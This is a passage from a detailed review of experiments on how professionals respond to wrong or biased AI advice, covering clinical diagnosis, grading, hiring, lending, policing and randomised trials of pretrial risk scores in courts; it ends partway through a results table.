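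Other studies find more clearly that wrong AI advice makes professionals less accurate than no advice. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021), general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions, saw made-up AI advice and then answered again. When the advice was wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 points from their first answers, while their confidence rose by 5.7 points. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice also lowered accuracy below the baseline.

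None of this answers Zwaan and colleagues' objection, because wrong advice from a person might have done as much damage. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* reports that when Gaube and colleagues compared the two sources, inaccurate advice lowered physicians' diagnostic accuracy whether it appeared to come from an AI or from a radiologist. Sánchez describes an experiment of this kind in which wrong advice did similar damage under either label, and takes the result as a sign of how clinicians handle advice under uncertainty in general. For doctors, the evidence so far mostly supports the objection.

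### Harsh and lenient errors in grading

The Greek grading experiment is one of the few to give professionals an identical wrong suggestion under both labels. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) measured how far each teacher's final grade was from the fair one. A teacher who kept the suggested 5 would be 3 points off. The table shows the average distance for each version of the exercise.

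| Version | Teachers | "From a colleague" | "From an AI" | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh (work worth 8, suggestion 5) | 677 | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 |
| Lenient (work worth 2, suggestion 5) | 662 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 |

In the harsh version, the AI label left the grade further from the fair one than the human label did. The paper's headline figure is a 22% larger gap, which is the adjusted difference of 0.30 points divided by the gap under the human label. The adjustment accounts for the teachers' subject, county, age, experience and similar characteristics. Without it, the averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. The adjusted difference is statistically significant, but both differences are small on a ten-point scale.

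In the lenient version, the label made no statistically significant difference. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from −0.63 to +0.41, so on its own it doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. But when Goulas and colleagues analysed all the data together, the effect of the AI label differed significantly between the two versions.

The source of a wrong suggestion can therefore matter, a possibility that Zwaan and colleagues' objection leaves open. Here it mattered in only one direction, and it added a fairly small amount to an error already present under the human label. We don't know how much of that error came from the suggestion, because every teacher saw a suggested 5. Some teachers may mark more strictly or generously than the answer key anyway. Their marks were furthest from the key for the weak exercise, where a teacher might well give credit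 for effort whatever the suggestion.

The explanation for the effect is less certain than the effect itself. Teachers rated the supposed grader on qualities such as ability and responsibility. Goulas and colleagues estimate that perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the effect in the harsh version, reasoning that the AI label raised it. This is hard to reconcile with their report that teachers rated the AI as less able than the human colleague in both versions. Teachers also gave these ratings after entering a grade, so some may have been justifying the grade they had just given.

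### When outcomes contradict the AI

In most of these experiments, participants never learn whether they were right. Doctors at work see how at least some of their patients fare, which might expose a bad AI. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this possibility in two experiments with a total of 223 physicians recruited online.

In the first, 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give a drug still under development and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the labels did not predict the drug's effect.

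The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients with the "high" label and 56% of those with the "low" label. At the end they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. They gave it 69.5 for the supposedly sensitive patients and 51 for the others, when the correct rating was 50 for both.

The physicians' choices helped make the AI look right. Because they treated more of the "high" patients, about 65% of that group would have recovered, compared with about 48% of the "low" group. To a physician going by a general impression, that difference would have seemed to confirm the AI. Comparing only treated patients would have shown that roughly 70% recovered in each group.

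In the second experiment, the drug was useless, and 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took it. The 118 physicians still gave it to 78% of the "high" group and 37% of the "low" group, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the "high" group and 47.2 for the "low" group, when the right answer was 0. Both groups now had the same overall recovery rate, so that rate can't have made the labels look right. But the average physician would have seen about 16 "high" patients recover after taking the drug and only about 8 "low" ones, and people easily mistake such coincidences for an effect.

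Vinas and colleagues concede that following the labels could have been sensible. The physicians knew nothing else about the disease, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. This is a good defence of the early treatment decisions but a weaker one of the final ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

Neither experiment had a group that was told the labels came from a human. The same team had earlier run the task with members of the public, without explicitly describing the classification as AI-based, and found the same pattern. The participants were different, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it suggests that a wrong label can mislead people even when they aren't explicitly told it comes from AI.

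### Mistakes made by a working model

A planted error reflects the researchers' idea of how an AI goes wrong. Some newer experiments instead use a working model and the mistakes it makes. This is more realistic, but researchers can't control where the errors occur.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. The experts judged 20 images on their own, and two weeks later judged the same 20 with an AI's estimate beside each one. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test.

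The AI made the experts more accurate on average. Their mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. However, in 67 of the 560 AI-aided estimates, the expert moved to the AI's side of the 25% threshold, which corrected a mistake in 29 cases and turned a right answer into a wrong one in 38.

Those 38 cases make up 7% of all AI-aided estimates, which the paper reports as its automation bias rate. The total includes estimates where the expert had been wrong to begin with or the AI was right, so the share of correct judgements that the experts reversed must be higher. But the AI may not have caused all 38. Judging tumour cells by eye is imprecise, and an expert who says 24% one day might say 26% two weeks later without any advice. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how often that happens.

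Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, as there were 19 with the countdown and 19 without. But the experts' wrong answers were further from the truth under time pressure, missing it by an average of 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4 without. With so few reversals, this difference in severity is only suggestive. The experts also moved closer to the AI's estimates in general when they had to hurry.

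In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions. They answered each question alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a language-model assistant that cites medical sources, and could revise their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

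Physicians switched 64% of the time when they had been wrong and CORA was right, and in 17 of 48 cases (35%) when they had been right and CORA was wrong. Accepting right advice much more often than wrong advice can help people using AI make better decisions than either would alone, but it wasn't enough here. The paper's figures imply that CORA's own answers were right about 87.5% of the time, five points better than the physicians who used it.

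Physicians gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought at least one citation supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 2 of 25 cases when they thought none did. The citations may have persuaded them, but the researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random, so physicians who already believed the answer may instead have judged its citations more favorably.

The same number of harmful switches can look large or small depending on the denominator. The 17 in this study are 35% of the cases where wrong advice could do harm, but only about 2% of all 736 decisions. *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, a study of how doctors classify deposits in the neck arteries, similarly reports that 4.1% of junior physicians' readings were right without AI and wrong with it. Such percentages can be low simply because the AI was seldom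 wrong when the doctor would have been right, so they don't show that doctors resist wrong advice well.

### Training, experience, warnings and nudges

Training professionals to use AI is the most obvious remedy, but there is little evidence that it works. The 44 physicians in Pakistan had completed 20 hours of training, and the planted errors still misled them. But as Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group. The training may have made no difference, or untrained physicians might have lost, say, 25 points instead of the 14 that these physicians lost. To find out, researchers would have to assign the training itself at random.

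Familiarity with technology didn't protect the Greek teachers. In the harsh version, the AI label had a clear effect only among those who rated their own technological skills highly. The estimates for some of these subgroups overlap, so the results don't establish that confident users are worse at oversight. One of the researchers, Rigissa Megalokonomou, told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that she is developing a course to help teachers recognise when their own judgement is likely to be wrong.

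Professional experience looks more promising. In Dratsch's experiment, very experienced radiologists read mammograms correctly despite a wrong AI suggestion more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of them wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries). Of the scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without AI but only 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced ones. Each of these percentages is based on just 30 readings. Rosbach and colleagues also found that experts with more years in the job relied less on the AI.

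A hospital can decide who works with the AI and who checks the result. If the pattern holds, a hospital that gives the tool to its most junior staff because they need the most help should also have someone senior review their decisions.

Warning people that an AI makes errors has had mixed results. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. In the classification experiment reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of warned participants later said they had noticed errors, compared with 82% of unwarned participants, though it is harder to know which answers to reject than to notice that an AI makes errors.

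The team behind the trial in Pakistan also ran the most direct test of a remedy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted errors in three of the recommendations. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average of assessments by three language models from different families.

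Physicians with these nudges scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9. That is a useful gain for something a software company could add cheaply. The physicians and the ChatGPT version were different from those in the earlier trial, so we can't subtract this gain from that trial's 14 points and conclude that nudges undo half the harm.

The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which of them helped. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped, since it marked which recommendations physicians should doubt. That makes it more of a second opinion than a nudge, and its value depends on whether the other models detect the mistake. Planted errors may be easier to detect. If ChatGPT's original answer was right and the researchers altered it, three other good models will probably disagree with the altered version.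 When ChatGPT itself gets a hard case wrong, the other models may well make the same mistake, and the light will be green. A trial using ChatGPT's natural errors would test this.

### Limits of planted-error experiments

The AI in these experiments is wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions wrong in the main part of their test, and the physicians in Pakistan faced errors in half their cases. Sánchez therefore treats the mammogram result as evidence that radiologists are susceptible, but not as an estimate of the effect in routine screening. Frequent errors may put participants on their guard, so professionals who have just seen 200 correct suggestions in a row could do worse than the experiments indicate. The experiments could also overstate the effect if researchers choose unusually persuasive errors, or cases in which the professional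 has little other information.

None of these decisions affected a real patient or pupil. The Greek teachers graded a single exercise, and their reward was a donation of €0.50 to charity. They also had a checklist that made the fair grade easy to work out, which a teacher with thirty essays to grade does not have. People may take less care when nothing is at stake, or more care when they know researchers will score them.

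*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients that looked for signs that doctors had copied an AI. Some patients had a consultation with a chatbot before they saw a specialist. The researchers could not reliably tell those specialists' notes from those of specialists whose patients had not used the chatbot, which counts against wholesale copying. But the trial did not plant errors, so it provides little evidence of what the specialists would have done with a wrong assessment. Researchers could hardly plant an error in a real patient's care, so experiments with planted errors will probably remain limited to invented or already settled cases.

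These experiments also rely on older AI models. The trial in Pakistan used ChatGPT-4o, and Goulas and colleagues checked that their wrong grades resembled that model's mistakes. The model's age matters less here than in a test of the AI itself, because researchers can attribute a wrong answer to any model. But professionals who have used a more accurate AI for a year may trust it more than these participants did, and its remaining mistakes are likely to be harder to spot than a grade of 5 for four correct answers out of five.

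## Experiments on whether human review prevents discrimination

A teacher can catch a wrong grade by marking the exercise again. Bias is harder to catch, because each biased recommendation may look reasonable on its own. A recruiter who sees an AI rank one man above one woman can't tell from that pair whether it ranks men higher in general.

Laws and organisations rely on human reviewers to stop biased systems from discriminating. EU law requires human oversight of some AI systems partly to protect fundamental rights, and Sargeant and colleagues describe meaningful human involvement as a primary safeguard in UK law and policy. They warn that laws that depend on human reviewers may be inadequate if the reviewers don't protect people in practice. Supporters of risk scores in court similarly argue that judges have the final say and can tell when to rely on a score.

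Human review can fail because the reviewer follows biased advice or, through selective adherence, overrides fair advice in a biased way. A fairer model would not prevent those overrides.

### Measuring bias in the final decision

Suppose recruiters see many pairs of equally qualified candidates, one man and one woman, and choose one from each pair. Without AI advice, they choose the man in 45% of pairs. An AI recommends the man in 80% of pairs, and recruiters who see its advice choose him in 55%.

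The AI moved the recruiters' decisions by ten points and reversed the direction of their bias. Evaluators would miss this if they tested only the AI, which had a strong bias towards men, far stronger than the bias in the final decisions. If they audited only the final decisions, they would find a slight tilt, five points from an even split, and might conclude that the recruiters had corrected the AI. To measure the AI's effect on decisions, evaluators have to compare human alone, AI alone and human with AI for bias as well as accuracy, using similar applicants each time.

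In an experiment, researchers can invent equally qualified applicants, or adjust statistically for the differences between real ones. Real hiring records are harder to interpret, because a hiring gap between men and women may partly reflect differences in qualifications, which may in turn reflect earlier discrimination.

### The Joint Research Centre experiment

The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, tested both ways in which review can fail. In its experiment, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between applicants, with or without help from an AI (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

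The applicants were 528 members of the public, who did two tasks that stood in for a job and a loan. In the job task, they added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. In the loan task, each received 100 units of experimental money (worth €4.30), which grew to 300 units, and decided how much to pay back. The average applicant got 61 sums right and repaid 108 units. Hiring professionals later chose applicants and earned money for each sum that one of those applicants had got right. Banking professionals earned the amount that one of the applicants they chose had repaid.

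The researchers trained AI models to predict these results. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score, which came from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Leaving out gender and nationality reduced accuracy from about 91% to 84.5%, and it doesn't guarantee fairness, because a model can still pick up differences between men and women through their incomes.

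In the experiment, 460 professionals had no AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one person from each pair. In the AI conditions, the screen showed plus and minus signs for each characteristic and an overall grade for each applicant. Professionals with the generic AI could therefore see that an applicant had gained marks for being male. The researchers also told them that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate. They told professionals with the fair AI that relying on it ensured they would not discriminate.

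The professionals were equally willing to follow either AI, and neither had much influence. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

Even this weak influence changed how the professionals treated men and women. Without AI, they favoured women when other characteristics were equal, although 51% had said beforehand that they preferred men. This bias disappeared with the fair AI and became a bias against women with the generic AI.

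The results for nationality differed from those for gender. Without AI, the professionals favoured Germans overall, though Italian and German professionals each said they preferred applicants of their own nationality. The fair AI did not reduce this bias, and professionals using the generic AI also discriminated against Italians. Professionals had rated gender as the least important characteristic, so they may have held weaker views about it and given them up more easily.

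Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that professionals overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. But those preferences predicted choices about equally well in all three conditions, so the fair AI did not reduce the influence of personal bias or increase it. This counts against the researchers' concern that prejudiced reviewers could use accurate, neutral advice as a baseline for discriminating more precisely.

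The experiment shows that professionals may not correct a biased AI even after a warning. It doesn't show whether they would have noticed the bias themselves, as reviewers at work usually must, because they are seldom told how an AI is biased. The participants' pay also gave them a reason to ignore the warning. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, whichever one they had, so resisting the generic AI on grounds of fairness could cost them money. An employer who rewards recruiters only for the performance of the people they hire creates a similar conflict.

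Interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers from the experiment suggest that participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They saw their role as representing the employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They considered themselves better than an AI at judging soft qualities and individual circumstances, but wanted clearer guidance on when to override it. They also complained that they were not told whether their decisions, or the AI's recommendations, had turned out well.

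The European Commission wanted to know whether people who discriminate when using AI do so deliberately, in which case restrictions are needed, or through misplaced confidence, in which case they need help. The interviews, although few, suggest another explanation, that reviewers recognise a decision may be unfair but defer to their employer anyway. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, and monitoring outcomes continuously, though the experiment tested neither measure.

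### Selective adherence among citizens, officials and police

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran several experiments in the Netherlands to separate automation bias from selective adherence. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. For some participants the prediction came from an algorithm, and for others it came from a human expert. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert, so there was no evidence of automation bias.

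The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and the difference was similar whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. Replacing human advisers with an algorithm would therefore not remove the problem.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc then repeated the design with 1,345 Dutch civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. They ran this experiment shortly after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits, and they suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but they had no results from civil servants before the scandal, so officials may have differed from the earlier participants all along.

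In *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen also found that Dutch police officers using a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system trusted and followed recommendations that matched their intuitive professional judgement. This tendency might help officers reject a faulty recommendation, but it also makes a fair AI less useful for correcting an officer's bias.

### Risk scores and defendants' race

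Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, developed a way to measure whether people use the same risk score differently for Black and white defendants. They recruited 554 members of the public online. Each person read descriptions of 25 defendants and estimated the chance that each would miss court or be rearrested if released before trial. The descriptions gave each defendant's race, gender, age, alleged offence and criminal record, and 304 participants also saw a risk score that did not use race or gender.

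Both groups judged defendants from the same set of 500, so the researchers could calculate how far the score moved the average estimate for each one:

influence = (estimate with score − estimate without score) / (score − estimate without score).

Suppose people estimate a 30% risk without seeing the score. If the score is 40% and people who see it estimate 37%, its influence is 0.7. An influence of 0 means people ignore the score, and 1 means they adopt it. Green and Chen also counted how often participants' final estimates were above or below the score they had seen.

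| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Influence when the score was below the unaided estimate | about 0.6 | about 0.6 |
| Influence when the score was above the unaided estimate | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Final estimates above the score | 30.0% | 22.0% |
| Final estimates below the score | 29.2% | 37.2% |

A low score lowered participants' risk estimates about equally for both races, but a high score raised them more for Black defendants. Participants' final estimates also exceeded the score more often for Black defendants. Race did not significantly predict these departures from the score once the researchers accounted for other characteristics. Participants tended to exceed the score for defendants with more arrests, convictions and missed hearings, and Black defendants in the data had more of these on average. The score already included this information, so participants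 in effect counted it twice. A reviewer can therefore treat two racial groups unequally without responding to race directly.

The racial difference in the score's influence was fairly small. When the score was higher than the unaided estimate, it raised the estimate by an average of 7.7 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.4 for white defendants.

The score also reduced errors for both races. Without it, participants wrongly predicted a violation for 17.7% of defendants who committed none; with it, they did so for 14.8%. For both races, the reduction was about 39% of what following the score exactly would have achieved. With the score, the error rate was still 18.3% for Black defendants and 9.0% for white defendants. An evaluator who measured the score's influence would conclude that it introduced unequal treatment, while one who measured errors would conclude that both groups benefited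 and a large gap remained.

Participants couldn't tell how fair the score was. Their ratings of its fairness were not significantly related to the difference in its error rates for Black and white defendants in the cases they saw. This is unsurprising, because 25 cases are far too few to estimate such a difference. A judge sees many more, but because of the selective labels problem, she can't observe some of the outcomes she would need.

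Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, point out that officials have to balance risk against other goals, such as a defendant's liberty. Seeing a risk score may lead officials to give more weight to risk and less to those other goals, in which case their predictions could improve while their decisions get worse.

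### Biased diagnostic models and explanations

If reviewers can't see bias in individual recommendations, one remedy is to show them how the AI reached its answer. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

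Some vignettes came with predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and others with predictions from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on. Medical Xpress' *Study finds clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (2023) describes how a heatmap could highlight low bone density, which is common in old age but irrelevant to the diagnosis.

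Clinicians' assessments were 73% accurate without AI. The accurate model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heatmaps. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points. Healthcare Dive reports that heatmaps recovered 2.3 of those points, which was not statistically significant.

The Hospitalist notes that the clinicians always did the two vignettes without AI first, so practice or fatigue could have affected the comparison. But neither is likely to explain the fall in accuracy, since the same clinicians improved with the accurate model. The published figures are for overall accuracy and don't show how much worse the affected patients fared than others. With a model that misjudges everyone over 80, most of the extra mistakes would presumably be about those patients.

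Jabbour argues that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the model's output, but not why. A doctor who sees a highlighted bone has to work out that the model may be using bone density as a sign of age, and age as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

The explanations in the Joint Research Centre experiment were much easier to read, with gender listed on its own line with its own grade. Professionals still followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, so hidden bias can't explain the result. They may not have objected to the bias, or may have thought it would help them choose the better performer.

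Explanations made no difference to trust in the Dutch police experiment either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw visual explanations, but the second increase was not statistically significant. Another study in the review found that non-experts understood and trusted some kinds of explanation more than others, but more trust in a biased model could make discrimination worse.

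### Newer studies of hiring and medicine

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues had 528 people screen résumés with simulated language models that preferred applicants of a particular race. *BiasLab* (2026) reports that participants chose applicants from different groups at equal rates without AI, but with a biased AI they chose the applicants it favoured up to 90% of the time. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) adds that people followed even a moderately biased AI at such rates. The equal rates without AI make it hard to attribute the result to bias the participants already had.

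*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors use the same advice differently for different patients. Fifty US physicians watched an actor describe chest pain. Half were randomly assigned to see a white man and half to see a Black woman, with both actors following the same script. The physicians answered four questions about the patient's care and could revise each answer after seeing advice from GPT-4. The researchers had checked that this advice did not change with the patient's race or gender.

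After physicians received the advice, their accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for the white man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman. The gains were almost identical, so there was no sign that physicians accepted advice more readily for one patient. The initial gap, which unexpectedly favoured the Black woman, barely changed. But with one case and 25 physicians in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference. A researcher was watching over a video call, which may have made physicians more careful.

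Evidence from real recruiters is more encouraging. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 searches for job candidates at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each search, an AI that matches CVs to job advertisements recommended 100 candidates. Recruiters could look through the list before searching the CV database themselves, or skip it.

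Kaya and Bogers divided the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the share of available men they contacted. A ratio of 1 means equal shares, and a lower ratio means women are underrepresented. For the AI alone, they calculated what the ratio would have been if Jobindex had contacted the AI's top recommendations.

| Who chose the candidates | Searches | Women-to-men ratio |
|---|---|---|
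| AI alone | 58,765 | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 21,695 | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who looked at the list | 37,070 | 0.854 |

Recruiters who looked at the list did not simply reproduce its imbalance. The ratio was 0.791 among the candidates they contacted from the list and 0.876 among those they later found in their own searches. Kaya and Bogers conclude that the combination produced the fairest results and that seeing the recommendations improved the later searches.

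The apparent benefit of combining recruiters with AI is less certain than the finding that recruiters corrected some of the AI's imbalance. Recruiters decided for themselves when to use the list, often based on the industry and the difficulty of the job. In the searches where they looked at it, the AI's top recommendations had a ratio of 0.710, which implies roughly 0.68 in the searches where they skipped it. A gap of about 0.03 therefore existed before recruiters chose any candidates, and the gap in the candidates they contacted was only 0.04. Much of the apparent benefit may come from the kinds of jobs involved.

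The ratio also counts every available CV, whether or not the person was qualified for the job, so it can't establish how much discrimination took place. And Jobindex doesn't know which candidates employers hired.

### Why the results differ

The Danish recruiters could search for more candidates, whereas the professionals in the Joint Research Centre experiment could only choose between two people. Searching further may improve an unbalanced list even if the recruiter doesn't notice that it is unbalanced. Jobindex also hides names, photos and gender from recruiters, while the professionals in the experiment saw each applicant's gender and nationality. The better result in Denmark may therefore be due as much to how the work was designed as to the recruiters' vigilance.

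The warning may help explain why the professionals followed their AI so much less than the people who screened résumés in Wilson and colleagues' experiment. But the gap between the two figures exaggerates the disagreement, because they measure different things. The 55% is how often professionals chose an applicant with a clearly better grade, while the 90% is the highest rate at which participants chose applicants from the group the AI preferred. Both experiments found that a biased AI changed whom people chose.

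The evidence on selective adherence is more divided. Participants in Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's second experiment followed advice selectively, but the civil servants in their third did not, and neither did Goh's physicians. In real child protection work, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found no apparent racial difference in willingness to follow a screening tool. How ambiguous the tasks were may explain some of the disagreement. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave participants a prediction that conflicted with the other evidence, so they could justify following either. Goh's physicians answered questions with correct answers in medical guidelines, which leaves less room for stereotypes to influence decisions.

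Older experiments may also underestimate the influence of current AI. The Joint Research Centre used simple models trained on data from 528 people, and Green and Chen showed participants a single number. A language model can give fluent reasons for preferring an applicant without mentioning race or gender, which may make its bias more persuasive and harder to see. To test this, researchers could give one group of recruiters biased recommendations as scores and another group the same recommendations as written arguments, and warn half of each group about the bias.

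## Randomised trials of risk scores in courts

Green and Chen's participants were members of the public, and no defendant went to jail because of their estimates. Two American trials have randomised whether judges deciding real cases saw a risk score. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge agreed with the score more often after seeing it, but the judge's decisions were not measurably better. In Utah, judges who saw the score released more people. Whether that was an improvement depends on how much an unnecessary bail order matters compared with a new crime.

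### The bail decision and the score

Shortly after an arrest, a judge decides what happens to the person until the case ends. In Dane County the main choice is between a signature bond, a signed promise to return to court, and cash bail, which the person must deposit before leaving jail. The judge weighs the risk that the person will miss a hearing or commit a new crime against the harm of jailing someone who has not been convicted. Researchers treat a signature bond as release, but some people pay their bail and go home, and some with a signature bond stay in jail, for example because immigration authorities want to hold them.

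The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American jurisdictions use, is a simple statistical score, not a language model. Its nine inputs are the defendant's age and eight facts about criminal history, such as earlier convictions and missed hearings. It does not use race or gender. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, its designers appear to have estimated the weights with logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and rounded them to whole numbers to make scoring easier.

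The inputs produce three scores: a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent crime. Each jurisdiction uses its own formula to turn these into one recommendation, which reflects how much risk it will accept. The judge is free to ignore the recommendation.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the Dane County trial. A court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived. Staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge the printout only if the case number was even. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family or criminal record. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that paid for the PSA's development, also helped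 fund the research.

### The selective labels problem

To count a judge's mistakes, researchers need to know how each defendant would have behaved if released. They can find this out for the people the judge released. They can't find it out for the people who got cash bail, because bail may have kept them in jail or changed what they did. A wrongful release therefore shows up as a missed hearing or a new crime, while a wrongful bail order, meaning bail for someone who would have behaved well without it, leaves no trace. ("Wrongful" here means only that the decision was mistaken in hindsight.)

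Comparing crime rates among the people whom different judges release doesn't show which judge decides better. Suppose a strict judge releases 50 of 100 defendants and 5 of them commit a new crime, while a lenient judge releases 80 of 100 and 12 do. The strict judge has the lower rate, 10% against 15%, but she may have achieved it by jailing dozens of people who would not have committed a new crime.

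The same difficulty affects any new tool meant to improve on human decisions. The data available for evaluating the tool come from the decisions it is supposed to improve, as D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*.

### How randomisation helps

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues show in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) that a trial like Dane County's can solve part of the problem. Suppose 75% of defendants would commit no new crime if released. Because the trial randomly selects which cases come with a score, this share should be the same in both groups, apart from random variation. The judge either releases each of these defendants or orders bail. If the judge correctly releases 50% of all defendants without the score and 53% with it, wrongful bail orders must have fallen from 25% to 22% of all defendants.

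The researchers don't need to know the 75% to measure the change in wrongful bail orders, because that share cancels out when they subtract one rate from the other. If the true figure were 80%, wrongful bail orders would still have fallen by three points, from 30% to 27%.

In symbols, let R be the share of all cases in which the judge releases someone who then offends, and C the share in which the judge releases someone who doesn't. Researchers can observe both. With 1 for the cases where the judge saw the score and 0 for the others,

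change in error rate = (R₁ − R₀) − (C₁ − C₀).

The first bracket is the change in wrongful releases. The second is the change in correct releases, which equals the fall in wrongful bail orders. Multiplying the second bracket by 0.5 or 2 gives a wrongful bail order half or twice the weight of a wrongful release.

This gives the difference between the two groups, but not the judge's total error rate in either. The calculation also requires that the score affect defendants only through the judge's decision. If the judge told defendants their scores and they behaved differently as a result, the unknown share would no longer cancel out. Seeing a score in one case must also not change how the judge decides other cases, which is harder to guarantee.

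### Results in Dane County

The published analyses cover 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the trial's cases, so the results are interim. Staff calculated the score even when they withheld it from the judge, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could compare the judge's decisions with the score's recommendations in both groups.

| | Judge did not see the score (943 cases) | Judge saw the score (948 cases) |
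|---|---|---|
| Judge released, score recommended release | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Judge ordered bail, score recommended bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Judge released, score recommended bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge ordered bail, score recommended release | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Total agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The judge agreed with the score's recommendation 69.9% of the time without seeing it, and seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. The release rate stayed at about 75% because the recommendation moved the judge towards release in some cases and away from it in others.

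To see whether the changed decisions were better, we can put the counts from Imai and colleagues' first analysis into the formula. For new crimes, they are:

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Released, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Bail ordered | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

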